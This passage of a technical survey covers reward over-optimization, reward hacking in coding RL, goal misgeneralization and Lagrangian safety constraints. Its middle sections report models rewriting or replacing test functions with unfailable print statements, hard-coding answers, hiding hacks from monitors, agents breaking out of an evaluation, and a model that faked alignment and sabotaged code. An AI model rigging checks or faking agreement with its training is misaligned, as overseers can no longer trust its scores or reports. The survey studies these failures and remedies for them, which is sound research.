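When the proxy is a reward model, researchers call this rise and fall of the true reward over-optimization. Gao and colleagues measured it in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

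They optimized against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast the true reward rises initially, and $b$ measures how strongly errors in the proxy reduce it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a gain of $a^2/4b$, so halving $b$ doubles both the peak gain and the distance $d$ at which it occurs. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data for $n$ up to 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

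At any given divergence, the true reward was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a divergence of 10 does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

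Some later methods skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, but they over-optimize too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length changed the results but did not remove the over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

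Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $k$ answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log k}$ better than average. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, and a learner gets no information from them about the rest. A policy with a divergence of $K$ can pick the best of about $e^K$ answers. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain, so a developer should let the divergence grow only as fast as $\log M$, because faster growth gives the policy room to exploit errors.

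Collecting more human feedback is therefore an inefficient way to increase the gain. If $\log M$ is the limiting term, doubling the gain requires quadrupling $\log M$, which means going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak true reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, and the fit remained good when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, not reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent, but real reward models generalize, and the tests used prompts that the proxies had never seen. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence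 for the curve than for the theory's explanation of it.

### Rare errors that are very large

Gao and colleagues show that ordinary noise in a reward is not enough to cause over-optimization, even though a search for high scores also selects answers whose scores are too high by chance. If the true reward follows a normal distribution and the proxy adds independent normal noise, the true reward rises by a fixed share of every rise in the proxy. That share is one half when the reward and the noise have equal variances. More optimization therefore never lowers the true reward in this case. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their curves to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

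*Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, argues that even independent noise in the proxy reward can cause optimization to fail if the noise is heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an error falls slowly as the error gets larger. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while the true reward stays the same.

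Suppose the robot's sensor sometimes adds a spurious bonus, and the bonus exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Under the base policy, bonuses above 10,000 occur on one trip in 100 million, and their average size is 20,000. Now suppose the robot learns to recreate the conditions for them on 1% of its trips and behaves as before on the other 99%. Its proxy return rises by about 200, but the KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.13. If it instead learns to produce bonuses above 100 million on one trip in 10,000, its proxy return rises by about 20,000 and the divergence falls below 0.003. No fixed weight on the KL penalty can prevent this, because the proxy gain grows without limit as the divergence shrinks towards zero. The true return hardly changes, because almost every trip is the same as before.

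The same trick fails when the error is normal with standard deviation 1. Errors that occur once in 100 million trips average only 5.8, so producing them on 1% of trips adds 0.06 to the proxy return but creates a divergence of 0.13. With a penalty weight of 1, the penalty is larger than the gain.

The weakness comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence, which keeps the divergence small when a policy turns a very rare outcome into an uncommon one. The chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues prefer, is about 10,000 for the first of the two heavy-tailed policies. Kwa and colleagues also examined existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so their result describes a risk with possible rewards rather than the cause of Gao's curves. Capping the reward also rules out the extreme case, although a large enough bonus below the cap can still do damage.

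### Automatic graders

For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result without human judgment. In a typical set-up, a program receives 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes every test. This reward avoids careless judging and accidental bias toward long answers. However, it measures only whether the code gave the expected outputs on the written test cases, and it cannot show whether the tests that ran were the ones the developer intended.

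Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built two such loopholes into a set of LeetCode programming problems. In one, the prompt mentions a function that will run the tests but does not show it, so the model can write its own version and pass. In the other, the prompt shows a few example cases, and a program that handles only those earns full reward. One model, asked to count the ways of colouring a grid, returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for nearly everything else.

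Training can turn a rare trick like this into a habit within a few hundred steps. Both coding studies discussed here used group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same problem and reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. If one hack succeeds in a group of 16 attempts and the other 15 attempts fail, the hack scores 3.9 standard deviations above average. If eight honest attempts also succeed, the same hack scores only 0.9. The algorithm therefore reinforces a hack most strongly when the model cannot solve the problem honestly.

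### What decides when hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, using 33 training recipes. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. In these runs, a model that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset, although earlier work had found that the initial frequency of hacking helped predict it.

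The training recipe also affected when hacking began. It could begin earlier when the developer put easy problems first, perhaps because the hard ones then came together, with few correct solutions to compete with the hacks. It could also begin earlier with more attempts per problem, which is consistent with larger groups being more likely to contain a hack. If a model hacks once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group contains a hack is 1.6% with 16 attempts and 6% with 64.

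SimHack is a small simulator designed to predict the onset of hacking before an expensive run begins. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt is correct, a hack, or neither. At each simulated step, it samples attempts and then updates the probabilities based on the results, including how success on one problem affects behaviour on others. Deng and colleagues fitted the update rules to ten runs of the small model, then predicted onset for eight recipes on the large model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average.

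For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others, and the error was 23.5%. The comparison reflects the variability of training as much as the quality of the simulator, because repeating the same recipe gives very different onsets. One of the eight recipes lowers both errors because both methods predicted it exactly. Probably none of its runs reached onset, in which case the scoring rule assigns them all the final step. Without that recipe, the error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

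Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. This gives a developer more time to stop a run while the model still solves problems honestly, but it doesn't remove the loophole.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked at the course of hacking within a run. They deliberately gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, permission to rewrite the test function, without suggesting that they use it. The runs went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds:

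- For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own code failed the new tests too.
- For the next 15 steps or so, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with limited success.
- After that they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with print statements that could not fail, and this behaviour took over.

Wu and Tang suspected that models returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions, and tested this by limiting how many correct solutions could count at each step. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, relapsed. These results agree with the arithmetic of the group of 16 and suggest that a training set far beyond a model's ability is itself a hazard.

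These experiments show that a model's score can depend heavily on who controls the scoring. After training with write access, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems when it still had that access. When Wu and Tang removed the access, it solved 1.2% of them. A developer who trusted the score with write access would have thought the model could solve nearly every problem. The hacking rate also depends on how hacking is defined. For the first loophole, Deng and colleagues count even a correct program as a hack if it comes with a rigged test function. For the second, they count a program only if it passes every visible example and none of the hidden tests.

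### Repairs to the training signal

Wu and Tang also tried to suppress hacking by using the network's internal activity. They collected pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker was taking a shortcut, and used the average difference in activity between the two sentences as a "shortcut direction". During training, they cut the reward of attempts that scored above their group's average in this direction. The best version reduced Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised its rate of honest solutions from 1.2% to 12%.

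In that version the reward is multiplied by $1 - \alpha\,s$, where $s$ lies between 0.5 and 1 for every attempt with an above-average shortcut score. At the chosen strength, $\alpha = 2$, the multiplier is negative, so the method reverses these rewards rather than discounting them. This probably explains why hacking fell so sharply from its rate of 84% at $\alpha = 1$. The method also reverses the reward for an ordinary solution with an above-average score. Training without write access worked better than any of the repairs, with 2.5% hacking and 15.2% honest solutions, and Wu and Tang agree that restricting access is generally simpler.

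Developers cannot always fix the loopholes in a reward, however. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by Anthropic that loopholes were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them, and a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation. They also note that penalizing a model when a monitor detects hacking can teach the model to hide its hacks from the monitor.

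An undetected hack may cause worse problems than a bad program. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (late 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it on coding environments from the company's production training. The model learned to hack, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its training and try to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts corrected its behaviour in chats but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

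One remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting. It still hacked, but it did not go on to misbehave more widely. Plausibly, the wider misbehaviour came more from what the model learned about itself by breaking rules than from the hacks themselves. Because the researchers had given the model information about hacks, the study shows that hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this would happen unprompted. The remedy also doesn't solve the original problem, because the model still writes incorrect programs.

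### Discounting doubtful rewards

If a proxy is most misleading where it is least certain, an agent could simply trust uncertain rewards less. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\,\big(w_m\,\sigma_m(s,a) + w_h\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average value that several separately trained estimators assign to the action, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among those estimators, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among human judges. The weight $\lambda$ sets the agent's overall caution, while $w_m$ and $w_h$ set how much each kind of disagreement counts.

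With $\lambda = 2$, the robot stops dumping parcels once the weighted disagreement about the nearest door exceeds 0.1, because the door's score then drops from 12 to below the corridor's 10. But if all the estimators learn from the same faulty sensor and the judges read that sensor's log, they all agree on 12 and the robot dumps every parcel, because the method can correct only errors that cause disagreement. It also penalizes good routes that the robot has rarely tried.

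The formula can also favour uncertain options when values are negative. An action worth −10 with a weighted disagreement of 2 scores −2, which beats an action that is certainly worth −3. A designer would have to keep all values positive or change the formula.

Singha tested the method in grids where an agent could walk to a goal worth 10 points or repeatedly collect 4 points from a trap. On the largest grid, the method reduced trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard algorithm. But the simulated judges made this easy, because one of the three gave much noisier ratings at the traps than anywhere else, so disagreement marked the places the agent had to avoid.

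The agent also seems to have avoided the goal. Walking straight there on the largest grid earns about 8 points, but the agent averaged 1.23. On the smallest grid its true return was −4.0, exactly the penalty for using all 40 permitted steps without arriving. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. For the largest grid, one table gives 274 trap visits over the last 100 episodes and another gives 10. The paper tested no language models, so it is unknown whether discounting would help with them. A 2023 paper on a related method, combining several reward models, for example by averaging, found that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

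Singha also ran constrained policy optimization, an algorithm that keeps a cost within a budget. It visited the traps about 4,300 times, as often as the standard algorithm. A budget limits only the events that its cost counts, as with the delivery robot's bump budget.

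## When the reward is right and the agent learns another goal

An agent can also go wrong when its reward is correct. Suppose the delivery robot trains on its true reward, 12 points minus one for each minute, and learns to take the two-minute corridor instead of the six-minute detour. Then builders put up scaffolding, and the corridor takes nine minutes. The robot steers neatly around the scaffolding and earns 3 points, although the detour would earn 6.

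This is goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal that its designer did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from the exploitation of a flawed reward by how well the agent scores on its training reward. A robot that dumps parcels in front of a faulty sensor scores highly, while the robot among the scaffolding scores badly. Changing the reward would not fix the second robot's behavior, because its reward is already correct.

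Goal misgeneralization also differs from loss of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. During training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of skill. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse.

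Leike and colleagues expected robustness problems like this one to correct themselves. That requires the agent to keep learning after conditions change, and even then the correction can come late. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent that kept learning earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It usually cut down all of them and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent never recovered.

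### Why training cannot separate two goals

In the building without scaffolding, the rules "take the corridor" and "take the quicker route" both earn 10 on every delivery. Training favours whatever raises the return, so a million more deliveries in that building would not favour either rule. The learner's inductive biases determine which one it learns. Inductive biases are the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to pick up some patterns more readily than others.

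Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a stand-in goal when that goal depends on simpler features than the intended one or yields reward more often along the way. In one of their tests, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. During training, the agent got the same reward whether it followed colour or shape, and the network's biases favoured colour.

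A small early lead can be enough. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a learner that mixes several fixed policies and adjusts only their weights $w_i$. If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn the highest training reward $r^*$, and the mixture as a whole earns $\bar r$, gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar r)$$

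The two policies earn exactly the same reward, but whichever has the larger weight keeps increasing its lead over the other as long as the mixture also contains a worse policy.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

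An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that picks at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

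Langosco and colleagues also tried placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents go for the coin far more often, and a larger share helped further. But 2% is not a general threshold. In a maze where they placed cheese at random within a region around one corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

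### Does the agent have a goal at all?

An agent that always runs right may only have a habit, and calling the habit a goal suggests an inner aim that nobody has found. The CoinRun agent partly supports this objection. Its network has one part that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible, and they were highest at the end wall. Yet when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the other part had learned to move right, so it is hard to attribute a single goal to the agent.

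Langosco and colleagues use a statistical test that compares how well a goal-seeking agent and a fixed table of responses explain a path through a grid. The test put the probability of a goal-seeking agent at 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong place and at 0.07 for paths that wandered. But they constructed these paths by hand, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

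Shah and colleagues avoid the question of inner aims. In their definition, a policy has misgeneralized its goal if three things hold in the new conditions:

- It is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task well.
- Its behaviour does not accomplish that task.
- Its behaviour does accomplish some other task well.

This is enough to distinguish an agent that follows the wrong partner from one that gets stuck, and it requires no inner representation of a goal. The boundary is still not perfectly sharp. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the division as a description of behaviour but points out that judging whether a target is reachable is a skill, so a single error can belong to both kinds of failure.

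The behavioural definition is also little help in predicting what an agent will do next. "Run right" and "run to the wall" both described the CoinRun agent's behaviour until the wall became passable. A designer who infers the learned goal from one test is choosing among several descriptions that fit, and the next change in conditions may show that the choice was wrong.

### Training on the levels that matter

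If the trouble is that training rarely separates the intended goal from its stand-in, the obvious remedy is to train more on situations that do. The designer may not know which situations those are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, let an adversary look for them. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the policy gets:

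$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

The adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains to reduce it there. Minimax regret means making the highest regret the adversary can find as low as possible.

Suppose scaffolding blocks the corridor on 1% of the robot's training deliveries. Always taking the corridor then earns 9.93 on average, and the best policy earns 9.96. If training stops once the return is within 0.05 of the best, the robot can end up always taking the corridor. An adversary would choose only deliveries with scaffolding, where this policy earns 3 points less than the best one each time. To get within 0.05 of the best return on those deliveries, the robot may take the blocked corridor on at most 1.7% of trips.

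Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both parts of this in general. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training may stop within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If the levels that separate the two goals make up a share of at most $\varepsilon$, training could accept a policy that pursues the stand-in goal everywhere. By contrast, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of levels open to the adversary. The first theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible, because it does not establish which acceptable policy training will find.

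Choosing levels by regret keeps the adversary from picking mazes with no way through, which it would pick if it looked only for low returns. Every policy gets zero return in such a maze, so the maze has zero regret and the agent would learn nothing from it.

The researchers tested the idea in three maze games, with separating levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agent learned the intended goal only when that share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. In the game where cheese usually lies in a corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some with less. The most flexible adversary could also edit the levels it had found. When given the exact value of the best possible return, it prevented misgeneralization in all three games at every share above zero.

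Designers seldom know the best possible return, so the more practical versions estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved in a level. In the third game, where an agent collects keys to open chests, the agent rarely achieved high returns by chance in the separating levels. The estimates were therefore too low, and the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels that the adversary seeks out, but a designer's reward is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations. An adversary looking for high regret under a flawed reward would train the agent more thoroughly on the flaw.

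Armstrong and colleagues use another approach that needs no rewards from the new levels. Their algorithm takes unlabelled images from those levels and produces two rewards that both fit the training data, roughly "get the coin" and "get to the right". After a person chose between the two, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of both, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The company that owns the algorithm has not published it, so these results are hard to check.

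### A constructed case in language models

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model in which the choice between goals is visible. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on example answers from two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt is labelled A and refuses if it is labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers.

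The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions labelled B, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed to answer them. Training on label B produced the opposite result, and the pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

In another version, the characters differed in how they treated questions marked with different years. After training on 2025 questions, the model still performed poorly on those marked 2026 and 2027, and more training on 2026 questions did not help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would always see good results on those tasks and poor results on later ones.

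The researchers deliberately put the two characters into the model, and they describe the result as an existence proof. It shows that a correct reward can strengthen a policy that fails elsewhere, but it does not show how often ordinary training creates such policies.

### Learned caution can misgeneralize too

An agent trained under a constraint also learns from a limited set of situations, so the same ambiguity affects what it learns about safety. Suppose the delivery robot can cut the chance of a bump in the corridor from 0.2 to 0.02 by slowing down at the right moment. In the training building, people step into the corridor only from the canteen door. A robot that slows down for people and a robot that slows down at the canteen door both average 0.02 bumps per delivery, within the budget of 0.1. If people start using a different door, the first robot stays at 0.02 and the second goes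 back to 0.2, twice the budget. The budget was right and the bump sensor was accurate, but the low bump rate in training showed only that the robot's behaviour was safe in that building, not that the robot had learned to avoid people.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and it could pick up shields (here a game item) for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. When the agent then ran for 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem. The unnecessary caution only reduced the number of apples collected. The canteen robot's case is more dangerous because the threat remains but the cue for caution has moved.

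Learned safety can also fail to generalize in a more realistic task. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight constrained learning algorithms by training policies to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated patients with three forms of diabetes, in three age groups. Policies that kept within their constraints on the training patients frequently broke safety limits on new patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin in ways the policies could not observe directly.

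The researchers then added a safety shield, which predicted each patient's glucose and steered the policy away from recommendations that looked dangerous. For two of the stronger algorithms, this raised the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13% to 14%. Kwon and colleagues do not call the original failure goal misgeneralization, and it may be closer to a loss of skill, since better predictions about the new patients helped. The distinction affects the remedy, because better predictions can help a policy that misjudges a new patient, while the canteen robot needs training or tests in which people come through other doors.

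Formal checks also depend on training conditions. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) notes that the gap between the upper and lower bounds on an agent's constraint violations can widen when the agent encounters different states in deployment than in training. An adversary like the one in the maze games could search for such states if it chose levels by safety cost, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested theirs only on reward.

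## How a safety constraint is stated and enforced

The delivery robot has a budget of 0.1 expected bumps per delivery, and its best feasible policy uses all of it. Over 1,000 deliveries, the robot goes through the corridor about 500 times and bumps into about 100 people on average. A single run of 1,000 deliveries has a 47% chance of producing more than 100 bumps, because the budget limits only the average.

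The same budget would accept a robot that tossed one coin to choose its route for all 1,000 deliveries. Half of such runs would have no bumps, and the other half would have about 200 each. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object to expected-cost budgets because an optimal policy may likewise combine rare catastrophes with needless caution the rest of the time.

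### What a limit can mean

The manager could state the limit differently. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries a day, with $c_t$ bumps on delivery $t$ and $C$ bumps over the whole day. The table shows how often the robot may use the corridor under each kind of limit if it picks the corridor with the same probability on every delivery.

| Kind of limit | Formula | Largest corridor share | Reward per delivery |
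|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 1$ | 50% | 8.0 |
| Expected cost at every step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le 0.1$ for each $t$ | 50% | 8.0 |
| Tail risk | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{10\%}(C) \le 2$ | 25% | 7.0 |
| Probability of any violation | $\Pr(C > 0) \le 0.1$ | 5% | 6.2 |
| Almost-sure total | $\Pr(C \le 1) = 1$ | 0% | 6.0 |
| Almost-sure, at every step | $\Pr(c_t = 0) = 1$ for each $t$ | 0% | 6.0 |

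Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst outcomes, here the worst tenth of days. At a corridor share of one half, those days average 2.8 bumps. Wachi and colleagues cover the other five kinds, and versions whose threshold changes over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

For this robot, the limit on every step allows the same share of corridor trips as the limit on the total, but it rules out some schedules. Five corridor trips in the morning and five detours in the afternoon would stay within the daily limit, but each morning trip would have an expected cost of 0.2, which exceeds the per-step limit.

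A limit on the probability of any violation is hard to optimize directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of violations instead, which is never smaller than that probability. The two are close when violations are rare, so switching lowers the robot's permitted share only from 5.2% to 5.0%. At a share of one half, however, the expected number of bumps in a day is 1, while the probability of at least one is 65%. A limit on the probability of any violation also gives no protection after the first bump, because the day already counts as a failure.

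Memory makes a large difference when the limit on the total must hold almost surely. A robot that uses the corridor until its first bump of the day, and the detour from then on, never has more than one bump a day. It averages 4.5 corridor trips a day and earns 7.8 per delivery, nearly as much as the coin-tossing robot earns under the much weaker limit. To do this, it has to keep track of its remaining budget. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state, so that an ordinary policy can act on it.

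A policy can also meet a limit on expected cost at the start of a day and exceed it later. If the robot tosses one coin each morning and the toss selects the corridor, it now expects two bumps that day, double the limit. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history the agent could reach. They prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy that ignores history is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. If the policy may use its history, an efficient algorithm finds one with close to the best reward that exceeds each limit by at most a small chosen amount.

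### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train a policy under an expected-cost budget is to charge it for cost and adjust the price. The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Here $J$ is expected return, $J_c$ is expected cost, $d$ is the budget and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

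1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.
3. Update the multiplier to $\max\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\}$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate.

The multiplier therefore rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. The right multiplier minimizes the highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ that any policy can achieve. For the robot, the corridor is worth $10 - 0.2\lambda$ and the detour 6, so the two routes tie at $\lambda = 20$. The highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ at that multiplier is 8, which is also the reward of the best feasible policy.

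Suppose the robot starts with a corridor share $p$ of one half and a multiplier $\lambda$ of zero. In each round, it adds $0.1 \times (4 - 0.2\lambda)$ to $p$, a small step in the direction that increases $\mathcal{L}$, while keeping $p$ between 0 and 1. It then adds $100 \times (0.2p - 0.1)$ to $\lambda$.

| Round | Corridor share | Expected bumps | Multiplier after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 8.0 |
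| 3 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 35.7 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 4.8 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 10.7 |
| 13 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 30.0 |

By round 3 the multiplier is above 20, and the robot starts to leave the corridor. But the multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising until the bumps fall to the budget. By then it is near its peak, which makes the robot avoid the corridor almost completely. The multiplier then falls too far, and the cycle begins again. Over a full cycle, the bumps over the budget are offset by the slack under it, so the average policy meets the budget even though hardly any individual policy is the right one.

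Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the cycle with a result from 1988. If policy parameters $x$ and multiplier change continuously and $g(x)$ is the excess over the budget, then

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\, \nabla g(x) = 0$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, and $A$ acts as friction. $A$ depends on how sharply the objective and the constraint curve. The robot's reward and cost are both linear in $p$, so $A$ is zero and the swings never die out.

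Some proofs show that the Lagrangian method converges to an optimal feasible policy. They assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the robot simulations they tried.

### Steadier multipliers

A faster learning rate for the multiplier shortens the swings. When Stooke and colleagues raised it far enough in a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the oscillations disappeared, but so did much of the reward, apparently because the penalty jumped between its extremes. Their alternative comes from control engineering, where the standard Lagrangian update is known as integral control. They add a proportional term and a derivative term, which makes it a PID controller:

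$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I \sum \Delta + K_D\, \max(0,\, J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}})\Big\}, \qquad \Delta = J_c - d$$

The sum over past rounds never falls below zero. The proportional term reacts to the present violation and disappears once the policy is back at the budget. The derivative term raises the penalty when cost is increasing, even if the policy is within budget, so it can prevent a violation.

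If the delivery robot gets a proportional term with $K_P = 100$ and everything else stays the same, it is over budget for four rounds instead of five. Its expected bumps then fall to 0.07 instead of zero, and from round 9 on they stay within 0.01 of the budget because the new term damps the oscillation.

The drawback is that the controller has more settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) points out. The settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If the manager counted deliveries as worth 100 and 60 instead of 10 and 6, the right multiplier would be 200, and every controller setting would have to grow tenfold too. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the policy's cost gradient to match the length of its reward gradient. Training then went almost identically when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

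Later researchers disagree about how much PID control helps. *Saute RL* found no significant difference from the standard update after considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID settings rarely transfer between tasks. Their controller continually estimates other influences on the cost, such as changes in the policy, and corrects for them. It also starts with the budget set at the current cost level and smoothly tightens it to the real one, so it deliberately tolerates violations early in training. Their best reported result is 74% fewer violations than existing methods.

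Limits that apply separately in every state make the multiplier harder to control, because each state may need its own value. A neural network can estimate these values, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it can also spread a high multiplier from a hazard to the safe states around it, which makes the oscillation worse. The paper proposes adding a penalty on the square of the violation.

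### Constrained policy optimization

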